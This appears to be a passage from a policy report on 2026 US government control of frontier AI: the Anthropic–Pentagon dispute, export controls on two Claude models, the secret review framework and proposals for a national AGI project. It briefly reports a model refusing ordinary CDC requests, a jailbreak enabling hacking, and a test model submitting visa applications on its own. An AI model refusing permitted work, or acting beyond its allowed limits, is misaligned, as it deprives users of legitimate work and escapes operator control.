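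The majority also relied on two incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The refusals show that a model's training can obstruct a government user's work, but the CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

The second incident concerned an overseas military operation, which press reports in the case identify as the January capture of Nicolás Maduro. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court cited evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. The California record gives a milder account, in which an unnamed Anthropic executive made a comment to a software vendor that Michael took as questioning Claude's use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation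 that the company had no objection.

The courts also disagreed about the government's motives. Judge Lin thought the government would not have imposed these penalties if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. The D.C. Circuit found that the refusal itself, not Anthropic's views on AI policy, led to the exclusion. It also excused as harmless the Pentagon's failure to follow the law's procedures before the exclusion, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

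### Where the dispute stands

Anthropic's victory in California does not return Claude to Pentagon systems, because the other designation, under FASCSA, still applies. Defence contractors must remove Anthropic products when a contracting officer tells them to in writing, but Hegseth's ban on all business with the company has no legal force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the Pentagon might now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions get in its way.

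On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later 17 former national security officials, from both Republican and Democratic administrations, supported the request. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their argument that developers will have less reason to build safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court.

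The rehearing request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three reversals are weak evidence without a count of the similar requests the court turned down.

### Who should decide how a model is used in war?

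The best argument for the government is that commanders must know in advance what their equipment will do. Suppose a warship uses a model to sort radar signals, and drones attack too quickly for the crew to approve each shot. If the model's training leads it to refuse, the crew will have no time to call the developer for an exception, and sailors may die. Michael says that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions.

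Democratic accountability also supports the government's case, because voters can remove a president who fights a war badly but not the head of an AI company. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he thinks a company that supplies something essential to military missions should not keep control over lawful uses of it.

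Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer knows how its product fails. Amodei told Michael that his proposals came from understanding Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's operational expertise. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which makes it harder to accuse him of holding the military hostage.

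"Lawful" is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because the executive branch writes many of the relevant rules. No federal statute bans autonomous weapons, and the main limit on them is a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite. A company that accepts "all lawful uses" therefore agrees in advance to any currently prohibited uses that the government may later allow.

The two restrictions should be judged differently. The limit on autonomous weapons is partly technical, like an aircraft maker's warning not to fly above a certain height. A sensible buyer would take it seriously, and the seller could lift it once the product improved. The limit on surveillance depends much more on a political judgement about what the law should allow. A company can decline to take part, but it has no special authority to decide the matter for the country. Anthropic mixed the two kinds of reason, also saying that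 dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

The government has the better argument about command, because the military cannot ask a seller's permission to use a tool it depends on in battle. But this doesn't entitle the government to punish a company for refusing to sell on those terms, since the Pentagon could have bought from someone else. The Pentagon's best reply is that other contractors' products also contained Claude, so cancelling its own contract would not have removed the model from them. That would justify keeping Claude out of sensitive systems, but not stopping a contractor from using it to write advertisements.

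### Memorandum 11

On 5 June, while both lawsuits were under way, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

Agencies must revise their procurement rules so they can quickly bring in the most advanced models "from multiple vendors". The rule against disabling or altering systems that troops depend on covers any "commercial entity or adversary", so it applies to suppliers as well as enemies.

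A model that runs on its developer's servers would fail this test, because the developer could replace it or cut off access. A fixed copy on a government system mostly passes, and according to Lin, Claude Gov already did. Trained refusals are harder to classify. If a model has declined certain tasks since delivery, nobody has disabled it, but an official might still argue that its developer is preventing its use.

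The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to its policies. This covers subcontractors too. The wording suggests that a single refusal isn't enough, but the memorandum doesn't specify how many are, or whether the company gets a hearing. Most of the policies are instructions to agencies, such as to adopt AI quickly and avoid ideological bias, so it is also unclear how a company would breach them.

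Agencies may make exceptions of up to a year for companies needed for national security work. They must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. Companies will probably first encounter the new policies as contract terms, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026).

The security help the memorandum offers willing companies may also include intelligence about threats, joint testing of models and support for security research that companies cannot do alone. A company that accepts gets better protection against foreign spies but lets intelligence agencies learn much more about its work.

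The Pentagon must revise its directive on autonomous weapons, DOD Directive 3000.09, and then review it every year. The 2023 version requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Lawyers at the firm Crowell & Moring think the revision could radically change the American approach. It will also affect what AI companies have agreed to allow, because of the "any lawful use" clause. The civil-liberties group EPIC objects that the memorandum removes guardrails on AI.

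| Deadline | Main tasks |
|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 (90 days) | Revise the autonomous-weapons directive; set rules for AI in national security systems; plan secure computing facilities and a test range; issue a classified annex |
| 3 October 2026 (120 days) | Speed up procurement from several vendors; form security partnerships with companies; start sharing data and models between agencies; begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts; write a training curriculum; prepare a risk strategy and standard tests |

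These dates are deadlines and don't show that agencies finished the work. Agencies could complete much of it without any public sign, since the annex is classified and the White House does not require them to publish their procurement reviews or company partnerships. The weapons directive would be the easiest for outsiders to check, because the Pentagon published the 2012 and 2023 versions.

### Did dependence lead to control?

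The idea that use leads to dependence, and dependence to control, partly fits these events. Agencies had used Claude for more than a year when the Pentagon, wanting to use it more widely, demanded unrestricted terms. How quickly agencies could give Claude up also suggests how much they depended on it. The State Department began cancelling its Anthropic services immediately and Treasury had removed the models within about a week, while the Pentagon had six months to do so.

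The government also kept seeking Anthropic's help after calling it a security risk. In April, Amodei met White House officials to discuss Mythos. Around the same time, the press reported that NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it.

But the Pentagon chose to expel Anthropic, which is strange behaviour towards a supplier it couldn't do without. It could afford to because it had alternatives. A simple formula shows how much they matter:

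cost of losing a supplier = value of its model − value of the next best model + cost of switching

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Claude is worth 100 to the Pentagon, the next best model is worth 95, and switching to it costs 10. Losing Claude would cost the Pentagon 15, so it should not pay more than that to control Anthropic. If a new Claude model is worth 150 and nothing else changes, the cost of losing Claude rises to 65.

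Buying from several vendors reduces the government's need to control any one of them, as long as their models are about equally good. The need returns when one company pulls ahead, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April. Such leads may not last long. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon completed one of the simulated attacks that Mythos had completed, so control over Anthropic that seemed worthwhile in April could have been of little use by the summer.

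Having several vendors can also make it easier for the Pentagon to control all of them. If companies compete for its business, it can put the same "any lawful use" clause in every contract and lose little when one company refuses. To the extent that other vendors could replace Anthropic, the Pentagon could demand more from it. The tactic would fail if all the leading companies refused the same uses. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court, but in a personal capacity.

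If Lin is right that the government was punishing a critic, the dispute reveals little about dependence, because a government can resent criticism from a company it doesn't need. The D.C. Circuit's view that the Pentagon was insisting on a term of supply fits the idea of dependence much better.

If the exceptions in Memorandum 11 become public, they could provide clearer evidence of how much agencies depend on particular companies. If agencies keep renewing one-year exceptions for companies whose conduct they have condemned, they probably depend on those companies more than Hegseth implied in his remark about other vendors.

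## How far does the government already control the release of frontier models?

A Pentagon contract can set how the military may use a model, but it gives the government no say over whether the developer also sells the model to banks, foreign companies or the public. No federal law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market for nineteen days, and OpenAI limited the release of another model at the government's request.

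The government can influence a release by law, by voluntary arrangement or by informal pressure. A developer risks penalties for defying a legal order but should suffer no consequences for declining a voluntary arrangement. With informal pressure, an official asks for a delay, and the developer agrees partly because it fears what the official might do next. The government used all three in 2026, and outsiders often can't tell whether a developer cooperated freely.

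### The response to Mythos

On the day in April when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called together the heads of the largest American banks. He called the model's abilities a "step function change", according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* by Horizon, which runs fellowships that place technologists in government offices. Before the release, Bessent and Vice President JD Vance had questioned the heads of major AI and technology companies about the security of their models. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, joined meetings with Anthropic about how to respond.

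The Treasury had played little part in AI policy a few months earlier. But it helps protect the financial system, and banks run on software that a model like Mythos could search for flaws. If the first model to cause such alarm had been good at designing pathogens, other agencies would probably have led the response.

Wiles reportedly wanted a voluntary framework, and the small Office of the National Cyber Director did much of the drafting. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May. The White House had already invited top AI executives when it abruptly postponed the signing, according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump said he didn't want the federal government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly intervened against the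 order.

The order changed little during the postponement. Politico published a draft on 22 May, and Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that the text Trump signed on 2 June was nearly identical. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, describes two notable differences. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with trusted partners, while the signed order allows 30. Some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order also gives the Commerce Department a consulting role. Companies argued over the number of days even though they would be free to refuse, which suggests that they expected refusing to be difficult.

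### What the June order allows

Under the White House order, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, had 60 days to build a system for reviewing models. They had to create a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of how well a model can hack. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, sets the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. Only hacking ability matters, so the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

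The three bodies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules that protect the company's secrets, and work with officials to choose trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will get the model early to strengthen their defences.

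Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, and the public may have to wait longer. Press reports, including CBS News's and Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), often describe it instead as a period before release. Suppose a developer gives the government a finished model on 1 March. Power companies and banks might get it on 31 March and then need several weeks to find and repair flaws in their systems. Trump set no limit on this second stage, so the public release might not come until May. But 30 days is a maximum, and a developer could give the government access for only three days before sharing the model with partners.

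Other parts of the order concern what happens once models start finding software flaws. The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. If several banks' models find the same flaw in a program they all use, the clearinghouse can confirm it once and help get a fix to everyone. CISA was to give organizations such as rural hospitals and local utilities access to defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

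Trump ruled out using the framework to create mandatory licences or permits for new models, but this promise applies only to the section of the order that sets up the framework. A later section preserves every power agencies already have by law and prevents companies from enforcing the order in court. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of its existing powers against Anthropic.

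### The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an is-informed letter telling Anthropic that it needed an export licence for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Commerce has regularly sent such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China, and does not publish them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign person anywhere access to the models, including its foreign employees in the United States.

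*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites press reports that an American company told senior officials about a jailbreak, a way researchers had found around the models' safeguards. Anyone who used it could have the models find unknown software flaws and write working attacks.

Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone, because it could not block only foreigners at short notice. An online service can usually detect roughly where a user is connecting from, but location is weak evidence of nationality. A Canadian on a work visa in Ohio looks much like any other user in Ohio. Business accounts are even harder to screen, since a law firm with 200 lawyers may never have told Anthropic which of them are foreign.

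Checking every user's passport would have taken time and would still have missed some foreign users. As a hypothetical example, if the models had a million foreign users and Anthropic's check caught 99% of them, ten thousand would remain, and each could put the company in breach of the letter. The export rule therefore stopped Americans from using the models too.

Anthropic objected that the weaknesses in its safeguards were minor and that other companies' models shared them. If this was true, officials had the same reason to restrict its competitors. Officials could reply that a jailbreak matters more in a more capable model, because someone who tricks a weak model into helping with an attack gets poor help. But Commerce had not published the letter or its reasons, so outsiders could not judge whether this was the department's concern.

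Just Security reports speculation that the government singled out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. The timing makes that plausible. But Anthropic also had some of the best hacking models in the world, so officials worried only about cyberattacks might well have started with the same company.

Lutnick partly relented on 26 June, when a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 got no such exemption. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, counts nineteen days of shutdown, which puts its end at 30 June, and notes that the government had not published how it chose the approved organizations. In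 effect, Commerce had used a legal order to require much the same staged release that Trump had made voluntary for developers.

### Did Commerce have the power?

The first letter relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets Commerce require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

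Commerce's argument looks weakest on remote access. When a customer in Lisbon sends Fable 5 a question, only the answer goes to Portugal, not the model's weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that letting people use software remotely is not an export if they receive neither the technology nor the source code. The opinions were still on its website at the end of June, and cloud companies had long relied on them.

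The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give the bureau authority over remote access. Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that the bureau lacked that authority. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

Commerce also had to treat the models as "technology", which the statute defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Commerce did not identify that item in its letter. Officials might have named malicious software, but people write that without Mythos 5, so it is hard to call the model necessary. The regulations do mention "models" in their definition of technology, but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered model weights, which someone can copy and carry abroad, but the Trump administration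 chose not to enforce it.

The worldwide scope is another problem. The regulation allows licence requirements for specific exports, and a requirement that covers every use by every foreigner in the world is far from specific. Mayer Brown accepts that officials had a factual basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence services would use these models. Officials could also argue that a rule covering only users in China would be easy to evade, because a Chinese spy can open an account from any country.

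Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the letter struck down, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Courts often decline to rule on an order that no longer restricts anyone, so a clear ruling on that question may have become less likely because the controls ended quickly. Without one, the next developer to receive such a letter might eventually win in court, but it would lose customers while it waited.

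### GPT-5.6 and the cost of saying no

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, another developer announced it was releasing its new models first to a "small group of trusted partners". It said the government had requested this and knew who the partners were. Mayer Brown doesn't name the company, but the description fits OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6, which De Mooy says was restricted for two weeks. The company called the restriction a short-term step and said it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for later models.

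The evidence that the government influenced this release is good, since the developer said so itself. No threat appears in its account. But the request came within two weeks of the Anthropic shutdown, and De Mooy thinks developers probably calculated that resisting would cost more than complying. One can write the calculation as a rule. A developer gives way when

cost of the delay < chance of retaliation × cost of retaliation

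Suppose, using invented figures, that a two-week delay would cost OpenAI $50 million and a forced shutdown would cost it $1 billion. If OpenAI thought in May that refusing a request to delay carried a 1% chance of a shutdown, the expected cost of refusing was $10 million, and it should have refused. If the letter to Anthropic raised its estimate to 10%, the expected cost rose to $100 million, and it should have accepted the delay. The government would then have gained influence over OpenAI by writing to Anthropic.

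The rule leaves out some good reasons for a developer to want a review. Government testers may find a flaw that the developer's own staff missed, and a company that cooperated will be harder to blame if a criminal later misuses the model. OpenAI also submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive", as CBS News reported in September. His praise is weak evidence because he has reason to be polite about officials who may review his next model.

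OpenAI attributed its delays and restrictions on Astra to its own safety rules, so Astra isn't a second clear case of a release held back at the government's request. One confirmed case is far from the general habit of asking permission that Leicht expects, although private requests would leave little trace.

### The framework that nobody outside can read

The three agencies finished the voluntary framework by their 1 August deadline. The White House then refused to say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News reported in September that the framework was still confidential. Neither the government nor a developer had to publish the results of a review, or even say that one had taken place.

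The White House said it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. People familiar with the matter told Politico that the reviews would cover only the most powerful American models and exempt cheaper ones. If they are right, Chinese open-weight models with strong hacking skills would fall outside the framework, even though the government has tested some of them separately.

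Semafor's columnist defends the secrecy by arguing that there is little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. He thinks the reviews are useful mainly because they give the government a head start on new hacking techniques, for both attack and defence, which it would naturally keep private. If he is right, the framework does more to help the government acquire a capability than to contain a danger. Thirty days alone with a new model could be very valuable to the NSA even if it never asked the developer to change anything.

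That argument supports keeping the tests secret, but not the threshold for review. De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable, but wants the government to publish the conditions that trigger a review and the time limits for completing it. Otherwise, she argues, the outcome depends on relationships and often on politics. She points to encryption, where officials kept their assessment methods classified but export rules listed the key lengths they covered, so a company could work out whether it needed a licence.

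Hacking ability is harder to specify than key length, because an engineer chooses a key's length in advance, while a developer has to train and test a model to learn how well it hacks. Officials could still list the kinds of attack that concern them without revealing the test. De Mooy also suggests a public threshold based on computing power or capability, which would at least warn developers to expect a review.

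The secrecy makes it hard to say how much control the framework gives the government. It works much like a licensing system if every leading developer submits each new model and waits the full 30 days, but it is closer to a courtesy if developers hand models over two days before launch. Control also depends on the agencies' resources. Horizon reports that CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. Horizon recruits people for this sort of work, so it has an interest in stressing the shortage, but an agency in that state would struggle to examine several models a month.

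### The Accord

Trump again chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). The one-page text commits them to "four layers of controls and audits", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI “Super Intelligence Force”*. These include internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board. Trump called the standards "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves.

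NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that Trump has also rejected calls for more regulation, arguing that it would hold the country back in its competition with China. These are good reasons to doubt that his administration is steadily taking control of AI, since a government that saw frontier models as a grave threat would be unlikely to leave their safety to the companies that profit from them.

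But Trump can dislike regulation and still favor control. A general rule restrains officials as well as companies, because a developer that meets the rule can release its model even if officials object. A private letter or request lets officials decide case by case. Trump refused to sign an order in May for fear of slowing innovation, and about three weeks later his Commerce Secretary stopped two of the country's most advanced models.

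CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that administration officials met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on a timetable. By the end of the year, the companies are to form internal teams, hire their own external auditors to monitor the safety of their models, and announce how they will check that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, minimum standards for internal controls are due, and an independent committee of each company's board should meet to review the company's compliance. None of these steps involves asking the government before releasing a model.

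### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to make sure the United States "continues to lead the World" in the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection and competition agency; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic. They report to Trump and Wiles.

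Giving the job to the head of intelligence looks like securitization in the looser sense. But Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and he has pointed to risk management there and at the Federal Reserve as a model for AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Two of the three vice chairs also run civilian agencies. Trump may have chosen Clayton because he wanted a financial regulator he trusted, not because Clayton ran the intelligence agencies. Either way, the official responsible for collecting intelligence on foreign AI now also leads the government's talks with American developers.

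The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, or until 12 February 2027. It commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control of models. Clayton said Sacks would lead it, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Since Sacks reportedly helped delay the June order, he seems unlikely to recommend heavy restrictions.

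The members discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting, but their leaders warned AI companies the same week that "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the force's first case, in which an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. Michael is now designing a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

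The charter reportedly asks the force to consider whether the law should require such warnings. For now, officials can decide after an incident that a company reported it too late, without having told the company how quickly to report. Early warnings could also give the government more influence over releases. If Michael's office learns on a Monday that a model has escaped from a test, someone there may well ask the developer to postpone a launch planned for that Friday.

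The Justice Department set up its own task force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the department wants to coordinate investigations of AI misuse by foreign states, criminal organizations and companies. Prosecutors deal with what people do with a model, so the task force gives officials no direct say over releases. It could still make companies more cautious, since Clayton has said the FTC and the Justice Department would handle any wrongdoing.

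In early December the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA revealed that American developers had told them of discoveries that weaken some of the cryptography now in use. The agencies studied the problem with the companies and concluded that it posed no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). They did not name the affected systems. The government can learn of sensitive results early without being able to stop their release, as when encryption researchers voluntarily sent the NSA their papers.

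Congress has left the voluntary system in place. Two bills were in committee in November 2026. One would make NSA reviews mandatory (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*), and the other would create emergency shutdown powers (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers that month and take over in January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

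### Which steps were extraordinary?

Few of the steps that Washington took over releases in 2026 went beyond what ordinary rules or politics would have allowed.

| Step | Kind of control | Could a developer refuse? | Extraordinary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order and secret framework | Voluntary arrangement | Yes | No, unless refusal brings punishment |
| Letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Law, on disputed grounds | No | Yes |
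| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Informal pressure | Yes, at an unknown risk | Unclear |
| White House Accord | Voluntary arrangement | Yes | No |
| Warning about late reporting | Informal pressure | Yes, at an unknown risk | Not so far |

The letter to Anthropic is the clearest case. Commerce invoked national security, gave the company almost no time to comply and departed from its own reading of the law since 2009. There is a stronger case for calling the letter extraordinary than for calling it a bold use of ordinary law, because Commerce had never before treated access to a model as an export. That would change if a court accepted the defense that Congress passed the statute for exactly this kind of emerging technology and that officials simply applied it to a new product.

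The controls were an extraordinary measure, but they don't by themselves show that the government securitized frontier models in the strict sense, which also requires an audience to accept that survival is at stake. The administration didn't win that acceptance from the public, or even seek it. Lutnick wrote privately to one company without first trying to persuade Congress or the public, and the controls were gone within three weeks.

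Classifying the framework's tests is fairly ordinary, since intelligence agencies have always kept their knowledge of hacking techniques secret. Hiding the threshold is bad practice, but it doesn't restrict a developer that can decline a review. That would change if officials responded to a refusal with an export letter or a supply-chain risk designation.

Whether the GPT-5.6 case counts as government control depends on what officials told OpenAI. Anyone in government may ask a company for a favour, and it is normal for a company to grant it. A request backed by the threat of another worldwide shutdown would be different, particularly if Commerce has no legal power to order one. If a judge ruled that remote access to a model is not an export, that threat would be much weaker, and officials would probably find developers harder to persuade.

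## What forms could deeper state involvement in AI development take?

In 2026 the government bought frontier models, offered to help guard them and delayed the release of some, but private companies still decided what to build. Some proposals go much further, and the furthest would have a centralized project take over all frontier development. The main arguments for such a project are about espionage and safety, and both make a much stronger case for government help than for government ownership.

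### Six roles for the state

| Role of the state | Who sets the goals? | Who holds the weights? | Who pays? | Legal power needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | The company | The company, sometimes with a copy on government systems | Investors, plus agencies that buy access | Ordinary procurement law |
| Security partner | The company | The company, with government help | Mostly the company | The company's consent |
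| Gatekeeper of releases | The company, but officials influence timing | The company | The company | Consent, export controls or a licensing law |
| Shareholder | The board, which answers to all shareholders | The company | Investors and taxpayers | Authority to buy shares, and a willing seller |
| Director of private companies | Officials, while managers run the business | The company, under government security rules | Investors and taxpayers | Compulsory orders for some of it, new laws for the rest |
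| Owner of a centralized project | The president and Congress | The state | Taxpayers | An act of Congress, and compensation for seized property |

This order is only approximate, because the government's control over a company can be larger or smaller than its ownership stake suggests. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly using money that Intel was due to receive as grants. It took no board seat and promised to vote with the board on most matters. Two months earlier it had received a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that carries no claim on profits but lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters.

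Both deals show what a government stake in an AI developer might look like, although neither company builds frontier models. A golden share that covered model releases would give a president far more control than 10% of the ordinary shares. Ordinary shares would also give the government a conflict of interest. If the government had owned 10% of Anthropic in June 2026, its export letter would have reduced the value of its own investment.

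A state can direct companies without owning any part of them. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points to defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin. The government usually has no stake in them, but it is their main customer, decides who gets a security clearance, limits what foreigners may learn and stations its own staff in their plants.

### Aschenbrenner and the Commission

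Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a government project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He predicts that one will exist in some form by 2027 or 2028. He expects Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site.

He argues that no start-up can keep its model weights from Chinese spies. He also expects superintelligence, or AI much smarter than people, to be the world's most powerful weapon at first. He thinks a democracy should not leave it to a chief executive. Competing companies may also be too afraid of each other to stop when a safety test looks worrying, but a government project with a clear lead could delay its next training run by three months.

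Aschenbrenner presents all this mainly as a forecast, and it is less specific than it sounds. He says the project need not involve literal nationalization and might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, which would make the state a director, not an owner, in the table above. Events in 2026 fit the early part of his forecast, since a jump in AI hacking ability alarmed the White House. But the companies have not merged, and Trump has mostly preferred voluntary arrangements.

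The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved, recommends first a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, though the measures it proposes are less radical than that name suggests. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority for defence orders, so a factory making electrical transformers would have to fill a DX order before its ordinary ones. Under these measures, neither of which deals with safety, the government would set the goal and pay for much of the work, but companies would presumably keep their model weights.

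### Soft nationalization

In 2024, critics of Aschenbrenner's forecast argued that soft nationalization was more realistic. They expected the government to gain control over AI companies gradually, choosing a policy to address each new fear and taking full ownership only as a last resort. After a theft of model weights, for example, the government might impose security standards and vet employees. If a rival state started hiring American researchers, it might restrict where they could work.

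The argument against expecting a government takeover is that officials want particular kinds of control, mainly over military uses and foreign access, and can get them without running a business. Taking over some of the world's largest companies would be extremely expensive and would provoke years of lawsuits. One objection is that these obstacles only matter in normal times. Congress approved trillions of dollars within weeks when Covid arrived in 2020, and a government that feared superintelligence might act just as boldly. But that fear will probably build over several years, and if so, officials will try cheaper measures first.

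Soft nationalization describes 2026 better than Aschenbrenner's project does. It is also harder to refute, since almost any new rule or contract can count as another lever of state control. A sudden government takeover would be good evidence against it, and so would a long period in which companies grew more capable while the state gave up powers it had gained.

### Making a centralized project safer

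Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether a government project is likely or desirable. Drawing on interviews with experts, she proposes seven features that would make one less dangerous:

1. Technical staff report to leaders at regular intervals, whenever training grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list of dangerous ones.
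2. Both staff and leaders can trigger an emergency pause, and the project must make a positive case for safety before each new stage.
3. A board of technical experts has legal authority from Congress to block a training run.
4. Internal auditors check how the project manages risk, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe.
5. A geopolitics division follows rivals' progress and plans for crises such as stolen weights or a military threat.
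6. A research team develops ways to verify international agreements that limit AI.
7. The board sets limits on how far AI may automate the project's own research.

For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system set up in 1959 to rush vital intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one.

The board matters most and would be the hardest feature to preserve. A president who had promised to beat China would be tempted to replace members who voted to stop. Most of the other features would work just as well in private companies if Congress required them, so they make a centralized project less risky but are not a reason to create one.

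### Spreading ownership or sharing control

Bostrom wants to keep AGI development in private companies but let people and governments worldwide buy shares in them. In his most detailed version, a single American "AGI Corp" sells shares even to rival powers, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The United States still regulates the company but promises not to seize it. To make the promise credible, the company could put some data centres abroad, or give foreign governments digital keys that, used together, could shut down its American data centres.

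He thinks property law is more trustworthy than an institution invented in a hurry, and that rivals with a stake in the company's success would have less reason to race or sabotage it. He also argues that his model is fairer than an American government project, which would exclude 95.8% of humanity. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). An American project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, while world share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

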